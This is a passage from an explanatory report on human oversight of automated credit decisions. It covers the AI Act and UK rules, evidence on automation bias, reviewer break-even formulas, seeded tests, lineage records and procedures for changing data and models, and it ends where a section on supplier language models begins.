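Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. They object that the duty falls on the provider, although many of the causes lie in the deployer's organisation. The deployer has to appoint overseers with the necessary skills, but nothing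 obliges it to deal with automation bias specifically. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that a reviewer relied on the system too much, and for many decisions the right answer is unknown. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, add that the Act has no provisions on the duration of oversight.

The UK, by contrast, replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. Wiggin, in *Automated decision-making*, notes that strict limits remain on decisions using special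 categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

The British rules apply to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this phrase in *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, draft guidance it published for consultation in March 2026. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, involvement counts only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO looked at how more than 30 employers recruit and found that they often relied on automated tools alone, without effective oversight.

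### Four ways to involve a person

A lender can have people review every case, only the cases that the system refers to them, or only the decisions that applicants appeal. Or it can have people supervise the system without deciding individual cases. *Human, Algorithm, or Both* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses the common terms "human-in-the-loop" for a person who takes part in every decision and "human-on-the-loop" for one who monitors the system and steps in when necessary.

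Suppose a review takes 15 minutes, the system refers 600 refusals a month, and 5% of refused applicants appeal.

| Form of intervention | Cases a month | Hours a month | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every case | 10,000 | 2,500 | Most of the time goes on decisions that were already right |
| Review of referred cases | 600 | 150 | Misses errors that the referral rule doesn't select |
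| Review on appeal | 113 | 28 | Misses everyone who doesn't appeal |
| Supervision of the whole system | None individually | Depends on the alarms | Comes too late for the first people affected |

The lender needs the last three together. A supervisor can see that refusals in group B have doubled, and needs the power to suspend the model. But she won't learn that one applicant missed two payments while in hospital and has paid everything since. The applicant can supply that fact in an appeal.

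### When review makes decisions worse

A reviewer who checks a model's decisions for errors can miss an error or overturn a decision that was right. For example, she might catch 60% of the model's errors but also overturn 10% of its correct decisions.

| In 1,000 cases | Model wrong in 5% | Model wrong in 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the model | 50 | 300 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 180 |
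| Correct decisions she overturns | 95 | 70 |
| Correct decisions before review | 950 | 700 |
| Correct decisions after review | 885 | 810 |

A reviewer with the same skill in both queues lowers accuracy from 95% to 88.5% in one and raises it from 70% to 81% in the other. When errors are rare, most of the decisions she sees are correct, so even a small tendency to overturn correct decisions introduces more errors than she corrects.

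Let *e* be the model's error rate, *H* the share of its errors that she corrects, and *F* the share of its correct decisions that she overturns (a different *F* from the model's false positive rate). Then

accuracy after review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *F*) + *eH*.

Without review, accuracy is 1 − *e*. Review therefore adds *eH* and takes away (1 − *e*)*F*, so it improves accuracy only if *eH* is greater than (1 − *e*)*F*. Solving for *e* gives the break-even error rate:

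*e* = *F* / (*F* + *H*).

This reviewer's break-even rate is 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. A reviewer who overturns decisions at random has an *H* equal to her *F*, so her break-even rate is 50%, which means she would help only if the model were wrong more than half the time.

The lender's model wrongly refuses 790 of the 2,260 people it turns down (35%) and wrongly approves 630 of the 7,740 people it accepts (8%). A reviewer with these abilities would therefore make the refusals more accurate and the approvals less accurate. If she reviewed every approval, she would stop 378 loans that would have defaulted and 711 that would have been repaid.

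Two complications weaken the case for review. The first is that the two kinds of mistake may not cost the same. If approving one future defaulter costs as much as refusing four good payers, the formula becomes 4*F* / (4*F* + *H*), and the break-even rate rises to 40%. Reviewing every refusal would then cost more than it saves, because the 147 defaulters approved would cost as much as refusing 588 good payers, and only 474 good payers would be approved.

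Many of the 790 wrong refusals are errors only in hindsight. An applicant may repay even though everything in her file suggested she wouldn't, and a reviewer who reads the same file can't tell. A reviewer could plausibly catch 60% of the mistakes that can be found, such as another person's missed payment recorded in the applicant's file or an income entered with a digit missing. To catch the rest, the reviewer needs information that the model didn't have.

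### Experiments with biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to return. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

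One group of 460 participants decided alone. Another 474 were advised by a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 by a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which kind of system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic, discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a much better overall grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. The advice still affected their choices. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair system favoured neither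 sex, and those with the generic system favoured men. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair one did not reduce bias by nationality, because participants kept applying their own preferences.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much greater obedience to AI recommendations. In their experiment, 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario they had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three candidates. Some of the simulated recommendations reproduced the racial preferences the researchers had measured in language models. Others were more extreme, recommending every White candidate and nobody else, or the reverse.

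In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the advice was biased, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. The researchers interpret the remaining 10% as a sign that people may notice severe bias but that noticing it isn't enough to cancel it. Experience with hiring or with AI made no difference. Participants who considered the recommendations poor or unimportant were still vulnerable to the bias in some conditions.

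The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Wilson and colleagues chose CVs of nearly equal quality, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a worse candidate, and little else separated the candidates. In the European experiment, the applicants differed visibly in income, education and interview score, and the participants had already said which of these they cared about. People seem to follow a system most readily when they see no reason in the file to disagree. This is a problem for lenders, who usually send reviewers the borderline cases.

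### Field evidence from recruiters, social workers and judges

Kaya and Bogers studied real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photographs and gender hidden, and contact about 20 candidates for each job. Since 2023 they have also been able to consult an algorithm's list of 100 recommended candidates. The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months and compares women's chance of selection with men's.

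| How candidates were chosen | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top candidates, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| The same recruiters, recommended candidates only | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters, candidates they then found themselves | 0.876 |

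The combination of people and algorithm produced the fairest lists. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the recruiters' own searches. But recruiters chose for each job whether to look at them, often based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so the difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may come partly from differences between the jobs. The algorithm's own lists were slightly fairer for the 37,070 jobs where recruiters consulted them (0.710) than across all jobs, which is weak evidence for this explanation. The improvement from 0.699 to 0.791 is better evidence for human review because it shows what recruiters did with recommended candidates, although it also compares different sets of jobs.

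*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) avoids that problem with a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A model scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The teams could see the scores for a randomly chosen half or so of the families. The trial included 4,681 children, and the researchers followed them through statewide hospital records.

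Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families than before. A broader index of harm improved by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income halved, but these changes were not statistically significant. The teams also investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but this result is based on a small group because only about 4% of the sample was Black.

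The first randomised trial with judges had a less encouraging result. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) discuss it in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts. The trial covered 1,891 cases. Judges followed the advice of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time, but made no fewer mistakes about who would reoffend than they did without it. Grimon and Mills caution that one analysis of the trial covers only a single judge.

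Overrides varied in quality. One study in the review found that judges who departed from a sentencing tool gave longer sentences to Black defendants. In another study, of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. They paid more attention to violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The influence of advice can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of Kentucky, where judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

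### Why the results differ

The Colorado teams could combine the model's score with important information it left out. The score was based on a family's history with the authorities and took no account of the new allegation, which the team heard read aloud before anyone looked up the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together the history and drew their attention to what had changed in the family.

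In the two experiments with biased advice, participants saw much the same information as the system, so they could add little except their own preferences. In the judges' trial, the advice may have been the problem. One analysis found that the tool's recommendations would have misclassified more people than the judges did unaided, so following them more closely would not have helped.

The studies also measure different things. Wilson and colleagues counted how often people shared the system's preference, Kaya and Bogers compared selection rates, and Grimon and Mills counted injuries. A reviewer could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Even a reviewer's willingness to follow advice may depend on how researchers design the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that it does, and criticises researchers who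 treat it as a fixed trait of each judge.

For a lender, the Colorado trial is the most useful of these studies, because it was randomised and measured what happened to people afterwards. Its workers had expertise, their own source of information, colleagues to argue with and a tool that predicted harm reasonably well, so the trial doesn't show that every human check on every model will help.

### Choosing which cases to refer

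Under the error-detection formula, the lender should send a reviewer the kinds of case in which the model's error rate is above the reviewer's break-even rate. If the score is calibrated, the refused applicants closest to the cut-off are the most likely to repay, so the model is most often wrong about them. Suppose the 600 referred applicants came from this group and half of them would repay. With the same reviewer, the lender would approve 180 more good payers and 30 more defaulters. The review would be worthwhile even if each defaulter cost as much as four wrongly refused applicants.

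The lender should refer some applications for human review even when their scores are not close to the cut-off. Faulty credit bureau data can push a good payer's score far below it, and no reviewer would see the file if the lender referred only close cases. The lender should also refer applications with contradictory data, such as an income on the form that doesn't match the bank statement, and applications unlike any in the training data. It should add a random sample of the remaining refusals to catch errors that nobody anticipated.

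Time is the other constraint. The 150 hours that give 600 applicants 15 minutes each would give only four minutes each if every refused applicant were reviewed. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had the same four minutes for five CVs. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the system tended to get wrong.

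The lender can find the right review time by trial. If doubling the time to 30 minutes raises the catch rate from 60% to 70%, reviewers will find 105 errors in 300 files instead of 180 in 600, so the extra time is not worth it. It might be worth it if the extra time lets reviewers telephone the applicant and raises the catch rate much further.

### Giving reviewers what they need

Faas and colleagues take four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own work (not exhausted, for example), and intend to do the job properly. A lender can unintentionally undermine any of these conditions.

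Requiring a form and a manager's signature to override a refusal, when accepting it takes one click, undermines the reviewer's authority. Reviewers should be able to approve a loan themselves, up to the same limits as the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against letting overrides harm someone's career, as happens when managers judge reviewers by the number of files they close. Professionals interviewed in the European study saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, which suggests that a lender that wants reviewers to question unfair refusals has to write that into its guidelines. The professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

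A useful instruction is specific. For example, a reviewer could override a refusal when a main factor is wrong or out of date, or when a document shows something relevant that the model didn't use. "The applicant seems reliable" should not be enough, because nobody can check it and it leaves room for prejudice.

Each file should contain the source documents and the model's main factors with their values, and the reviewer should be able to contact the applicant. In borderline cases, contacting the applicant matters more than anything in the file, because a phone call or a recent payslip can supply information the model lacked.

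The order in which the reviewer sees the documents and the score probably matters too. The lender could have her read the documents and record a provisional decision before it shows her the score. The Colorado teams worked in a similar order, but the trial didn't compare it with any other, so we can't tell whether the order caused the improvement. Hiding the score is pointless if the queue contains only refusals, because the reviewer then knows what the model decided. The lender should therefore mix in some approvals, which it can also use to measure her false alarms. It doesn't have to act on every disagreement.

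Training should include practice on cases where the model was wrong. Telling people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough. In the hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations before screening the CVs raised the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. This shows that preparation can change decisions, but not that it makes them more accurate, because the candidates were about equally qualified.

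Appeals need a reviewer who didn't take part in the first decision. The applicant should be able to send new evidence with her appeal, and the refusal letter should include instructions for doing so.

### Testing whether explanations help

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers judge a model's refusal better when they know the reasons for it. The participants in the European experiment saw a plus or minus grade for every characteristic, including gender and nationality, and the advice still made them more likely to discriminate. The Colorado teams' decisions improved although they received no explanation of a family's score and knew only what kinds of data went into it. Wilson and colleagues cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, especially in difficult tasks, and other research in which the effect depended on the type of explanation. Corrêa and colleagues list over-reliance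 among the side effects of transparency.

A lender should test its explanations on its own reviewers, measuring both how many of the model's errors they miss and how many correct decisions they overturn. Suppose that listing the model's main factors raises the share of errors reviewers catch from 60% to 75%, but also makes them more suspicious, so that they overturn 15% of correct decisions instead of 10%. If *e* is the share of cases in the queue that are errors, the explanation corrects an extra 0.15*e* of all cases and wrongly overturns an extra 0.05(1 − *e*). It helps only if more than 25% of the cases are errors. The lender could show it for borderline refusals if half of them are wrong, and leave it out of a random check of approvals if fewer than a quarter of those are wrong.

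To detect a rise from 60% to 75% with reasonable confidence, the lender needs about 150 known errors reviewed with the explanation and 150 without. Giving explanations to some reviewers and not others would be better than alternating them from file to file, since a reviewer may apply what she learned from one explanation to the next file. Splitting by reviewer requires somewhat more cases, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

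### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. Participants in the European study complained that they had no feedback on their own performance or the system's. In lending, it takes two years to learn whether approving a loan was the right decision, and reviewers never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Seeded test cases solve part of this problem. The lender plants a known error, such as another person's missed payment, in some old applications and puts them in the ordinary queue, along with others that staff have verified as correct. Reviewers should know that the lender does this, but not which files are tests. The files with planted errors measure *H*, and the verified files measure *F*. With 25 planted errors a month, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the lender needs a year of tests to know the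 team's rate to within 6 points. But it can tell each reviewer the answer straight away, so the tests also serve as training.

Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble real ones in kind and not be so frequent that reviewers start to look for tricks. They test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that a careful person could find. A reviewer may spot every planted error and still be no better than the model at judging which borrowers will repay.

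Override rates are easier to collect, but they are also easier to misread. In a queue where 5% of the model's decisions are wrong, the reviewer described earlier would override 125 cases in 1,000, and 95 of those overrides would be mistakes. A manager might think she was the most diligent member of the team and that a colleague who never overrode the model was lazy, even though the colleague's results would be more accurate. A rate near zero could mean that reviewers are approving the model's decisions without checking them or that the model is nearly always right, and only the seeded cases can show which.

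The lender should also break down overrides by group, because reviewers can make lending decisions unfair even when the model is fair. The model approves 90% of good payers in both groups. Suppose reviewers saw every refusal and approved 60% of those wrongly refused in group A, but only 20% in group B. The final approval rates for good payers would be 96% and 92%. That four-point gap exceeds the lender's three-point limit, even though every override was correct.

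About 130 of the 600 cases referred each month would come from group B. If reviewers overturn 35% of them, the margin of error for a single month is about 8 percentage points, so the lender should combine several months of data before it draws conclusions about the team, and more months before it judges any one reviewer. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which these records would provide.

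### Does oversight excuse bad systems?

Ben Green made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people are mostly unable to do what the rules require, and that the rules therefore make matters worse by lending legitimacy to flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful model by pointing out that a person has the final say. When something goes wrong, a caseworker who had little chance of preventing it takes the blame instead of the people who chose to buy the model.

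The experiments support part of this. The professionals in the European study did not stop discrimination even after an explicit warning. A lender that gave its reviewers four minutes per refusal could truthfully tell a regulator that a person had examined every one.

Corrêa and colleagues, who defend oversight, identify three purposes for it: correcting errors and bias, keeping a person accountable, and allowing for empathy and individual circumstances. They accept that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack time and knowledge, but still think it is better to have the extra safeguard, at least from a regulator's point of view. The applicant who fell behind during a hospital stay needs someone who can listen to her, however accurate the model is on average. The Colorado trial also shows that people can do better with a model than alone.

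Green proposed requiring organisations to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works before they rely on it. The lender can use the seeded cases to hold itself to that standard. If its reviewers catch 30% of errors and overturn 15% of correct decisions, their break-even rate is 33%, so review would make a queue with a 20% error rate less accurate. The lender could not then count review as a safeguard when deciding whether the model is fit for release.

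## Tracking changes to data, model and settings

The lender's tests of its model, explanations and reviewers apply only to the versions it tested. After a few separate changes, the system may refuse loans based on a combination of data, model and rules that nobody has tested together. The lender therefore needs a record of everything that can change a decision, and a procedure for changing any of those things.

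### What can change a decision

| What can change | Example | How the lender records it |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | A credit bureau changes the format of a field | Snapshot and fingerprint of the raw inputs, with schema and range checks |
| Feature code | An engineer changes how the system counts late payments | Code version |
| Labels | "Default" comes to mean 60 days late instead of 90 | Dated definition |
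| Training set | Analysts drop loans from before 2023 | Snapshot, fingerprint and datasheet |
| Model | A retrained version replaces the old one | Model registry and model card |
| Cut-off and business rules | Managers raise the cut-off to reduce losses | Configuration log |
| Explanation settings | Staff choose a different comparison group for reasons | Configuration log |
| Reviewer instructions | Reviewers may now accept bank statements as proof of income | Dated copy, and a log of each review |
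| Supplier's model and prompt | A language model that reads bank statements gets an update | Model name requested and returned, full prompt, settings and date |

A snapshot is a copy of the data as they were at a particular time. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one digit of one applicant's income changes the fingerprint, so the lender can use it to prove that a file is the one it used. The lender also needs the snapshot, because it can't restore a lost file from a fingerprint.

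Schema checks confirm that each record has the expected fields in the expected format, for example that income is a number. Range checks confirm that the values are plausible. A model registry is a catalogue of trained models that stores each version with its test results and the approver's name. The configuration log should record the old value, new value, date and person responsible for each change to settings that people can change from a menu without editing the code.

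Datasheets and model cards are documents for people to read. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes datasheets as standard accounts of a dataset's origin, contents, intended use and limitations, and model cards as similar accounts of a model's abilities and test results. They are useful to a new employee or a regulator, but they go out of date easily. Each one should include the fingerprint of the version it describes, so that a reader can tell whether it still applies.

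Companies often forget to record what the reviewers did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people take part in decisions, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The lender should record what the reviewer saw, what she changed and why.

### Linking the records

Lineage is the record linking a decision to the exact data, code, model version and settings that produced it. The lender gives every decision a number and stores under it the fingerprint of the raw inputs, the versions of the code, model and configuration, the score, the reasons and any action by a reviewer. The model version links to an entry in the registry, which links to the training run and the data, labels and code used in it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends giving each training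 run a unique number so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced a model.

A lender can follow these links back from a decision to the bureau file behind it when an applicant complains, or forward from faulty data to everyone affected when a supplier admits to a fault. After the Equifax error of 2022, for example, a lender with good lineage could have listed every application it scored with Equifax data between March 17 and April 8.

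### Reproducing an old decision

To test its lineage records, the lender picks an old decision and tries to reproduce the score and the reasons. Someone outside the team that built the model should do this, using only the records. If that person has to ask an engineer which settings were in use at the time, the records have failed the test.

In the earlier example, the lender refused a low-rate loan to an applicant who scored −0.4. She had a utilisation of 70%, an income of $40,000 and accounts two years old on average. A year later, the tester retrieves the stored inputs, rebuilds the features with the recorded code, loads the recorded model and applies the cut-off and business rules from the day of the decision. The tester then generates the reasons, using the same comparison group and random seed, and compares them with the letter.

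A wrong answer can help her find the gap in the records. If she gets −0.3, the code has probably calculated the age of the accounts from today's date, which makes them three years old. If she gets −0.275, she has loaded the retrained model, with its weight of −0.035 on utilisation.

The lender's release conditions require it to reproduce every decision in a sample of 50. Even if it reproduces all 50, the true failure rate could be nearly 6%, so it should repeat the test regularly. The sample should include refusals by business rules, overrides and decisions by older model versions, since these are most likely to have incomplete records. Reproducing a decision shows that its records are complete, but the decision may still have been wrong.

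### When missing incomes arrive as zero

Suppose the lender buys verified incomes from a supplier, which leaves the field blank when it can't find an applicant's income. The lender's code fills each blank with the average income, and the model approves these applicants about as often as others in their group. Then the supplier starts sending a zero instead of a blank. The code treats the zero as a real income, and the model rejects every affected applicant.

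| Each month | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants with missing income | 320 (4%) | 240 (12%) |
| Approvals before the change | 6,240 | 1,500 |
| Approvals lost | about 250 | 180 |
| Approvals after the change | about 5,990 | 1,320 |
| Selection rate after the change | 74.9% | 66% |

The selection-rate ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.88. A lender that relied on the four-fifths rule would do nothing, because 0.88 is still above 0.8. But if the affected applicants are otherwise typical of their groups, about 390 of the 430 who lose their approval each month would have repaid. The true positive rate falls to 86.4% in group A and 79.2% in group B, a gap of 7.2 points, which is more than twice the lender's limit. The lender would have to wait two years for the outcomes it needs to measure this gap.

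| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Income must be a number | Passes, because zero is a number |
| Income must be between $0 and $2 million | Passes |
| Alarm if average income changes by 10% | Stays silent, because the average falls by only 5.6% |
| Alarm if more incomes are missing | Stays silent, because the share missing falls from 5.6% to zero |
| Alarm if the share of missing incomes changes in either direction | Goes off on the first day |
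| Alarm if more than 1% of incomes are zero | Goes off on the first day |
| Rerun of stored old applications | Passes, because the stored files still contain blanks |
| Ratio at the end of the month | Is probably below 0.90, after 430 lost approvals |
| Sequential test of the gap in selection rates | Probably takes more than ten months |

The sequential test is slow because the gap in selection rates, now 8.9 points, is only about one point above the tolerance. The alarm for zero incomes is much faster. Of the roughly 333 applications the lender receives each day, about 19 would show an income of zero, when normally almost none do. If the lender stopped the problem that evening, it would have lost about 14 approvals.

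This alarm should also stop the refusals, for example by sending every application with a zero income to a reviewer until someone has spoken to the supplier. Better still, the lender could require the supplier to give notice of format changes and to send the same applicants' data in both the old and new formats for a week. Comparing the two files field by field would reveal the problem before it affected anyone.

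Without such a check, the lender might see more refusals for low income and blame the economy. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to trace such a change to its source. Engineers draw a map of what affects what, from the outside world through the data and the model to the decision. They then ask which team's part of the system changed, which component within it changed, and whether something outside could explain the change. The proposal is still untested. Here it would lead engineers to the point where incomes enter the system, and the cause could be either a fault or a real fall in incomes. The lender could tell which by checking whether every blank had become a zero, because layoffs would reduce many people's incomes but wouldn't fill in the blanks.

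### A procedure for making changes

The amount of testing should depend on the kind of change. The lender should define the categories of change in advance, because a team in a hurry is otherwise likely to call every change routine.

| Kind of change | Examples | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Scheduled retraining on the same kind of data | Error rates, selection rates and reasons for each group |
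| Significant | A new feature, supplier, cut-off, business rule or explanation method | Every release condition that the change could affect |
| New use | A new product, region or type of applicant | Everything, starting from the requirements |
| Emergency | Blocking a faulty data feed | The fault itself at once, and the rest within days |

Changes to reviewer instructions belong in the second row, and the lender can retest them with its seeded cases. The lender should also avoid making several changes at once. If it retrains the model and raises the cut-off on the same day, it will struggle to tell which change caused a new gap between groups.

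Next, the lender runs the old and new versions on the same applications and compares the results for each group. For example, it might compare a retrained model with the previous one using last month's 10,000 applications.

| Last month's applications | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both versions | 6,100 | 1,380 |
| Approved only by the old version | 140 | 120 |
| Approved only by the new version | 200 | 60 |
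| All approvals by the new version | 6,300 | 1,440 |

Each version approves 7,740 people in total, so a manager who looked only at the approval rate would see no change. The ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.91, which is within the limit, but twice as many people in group B lose an approval as gain one. The lender should read some of those 120 files before going further.

Using the same applications also makes the comparison more precise, because it removes chance differences between one month's applicants and the next. Group B's net loss of 60 approvals, a three-point fall, is about 4.5 standard errors; it would have been only about 2.2 if the lender had compared two different months.

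The old version refused the 260 people whom only the new version would approve, so comparing the two versions on old cases can't show whether those people would have repaid, except for the few the lender approved at random.

The lender can then run the new version in shadow mode, where it scores live applications while the old version still makes the decisions. This tests the new version on current data without affecting applicants. If the results are good, the lender can let the new version decide a random 5% of applications. A single region would be a poor choice for this trial because its applicants may differ from those elsewhere.

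A small release limits the harm from a mistake. If the new version had a fault as serious as the missing-income problem, it would prevent about 22 approvals a month instead of 430. But a release covering 5% of applications would include only about 100 a month from group B, so the margin of error on that group's selection rate would be about 8.5 points. The lender should therefore judge fairness mainly from the comparison on the same cases. The small release is better for finding problems that appear only in real use, such as letters that give the wrong reasons or reviewers who find the new explanations confusing.

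Finally, the lender should keep the old model, with the feature code and settings it needs, and practise switching back to it. This wouldn't help with the missing incomes, because the old model would receive the same zeros. For a problem in the data, the lender should switch to an earlier feed or a human reviewer.

### Automatic retraining or approved releases

*A Software Engineering Perspective on Building Production-Ready Machine Learning Systems* defines continuous training as automating both the retraining of a model and its release into production. Alternatively, a person can approve each release. Automation is cheaper and reacts faster to drift, which matters a great deal when outcomes arrive quickly, as they do for a model that predicts which advertisement someone will click.

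Frequent retraining is less useful in lending, because a model retrained every night would learn mostly about loans made two years ago. It is also riskier, because each new version can make earlier advice to applicants wrong or, as in the Veterans Affairs study, change the gap between groups.

Automatic retraining can also make a data fault harder to find. While the supplier is sending zeros for income, the lender refuses every affected applicant except the few it approves at random. Most of those few will repay, and a model retrained on them could learn that people with no income are good borrowers. Refusals would fall back towards normal, so nobody would look for the fault. The model might then approve people who really have no income and can't afford the loan.

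A sensible compromise for the lender is to automate training and testing but leave the release to a person. The tests should compare each new version with the last one the lender fully reviewed, as well as with the version it replaces. If they compared it only with the version it replaces and allowed the ratio to fall by 0.01 each time, six releases could lower the ratio from 0.96 to 0.90 without failing a test.

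### Logs and substantial modification under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The Act sets out minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender must decide what its logs should contain.

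The six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to providers as well as deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks and other regulated financial institutions must keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is too short for this lender because its loan outcomes aren't known for two years. It should keep the logs for longer where data protection law allows, and record its reasons for doing so.

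A substantial modification is a change made after release that the provider didn't plan for in its original conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. A system modified in this way needs a new assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using it. The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them.

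It's often hard to say which changes count as substantial. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also starts to use it for promotions, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the modification is likely to be substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications or lowers the cut-off through the vendor's own menu, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model. Much depends on what the original assessment anticipated. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this.

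The lender should therefore describe the changes it expects to make in the first assessment. These might include retraining every quarter on the same kinds of data and moving the cut-off within a stated range, provided that each version meets the fairness limits. If a change turns out to be substantial, the lender may not have to repeat the whole assessment. Schnurr notes that the Commission's general guide to EU product rules doesn't require a company to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

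Monitoring each system separately can miss a serious change. In another of Schnurr's examples, one hospital model rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. A planned update could improve the first model but make the second less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second. A lender could have the same problem if a credit bureau recalibrated the score that the lender's model uses.

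The lender will also need these records to show exactly what the system's design was on December 2, 2027, when the high-risk rules take effect. A system already in use on that date stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments (Council of the European Union, 2026).

### Predetermined change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for changes that a company can foresee. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk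 (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three main routes to the US market and that some modifications still require a new submission.

Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, lists three parts of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP): a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. A lender doesn't need the FDA's permission, but it could use the same format. It might list quarterly retraining with the same features as a permitted modification. The protocol would require comparing the old and new models on the same 10,000 applications, using the lender's existing fairness limits. The impact assessment would cover who might lose out, such as people with short credit histories, and how the lender would notice.

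The main difference from the AI Act is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. Under the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved. A provider could therefore describe its future changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as substantial, and this might go unnoticed until a regulator investigated.

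### Language models that suppliers update or retire

Many companies use language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier can change the model at any time, and the company may not notice.

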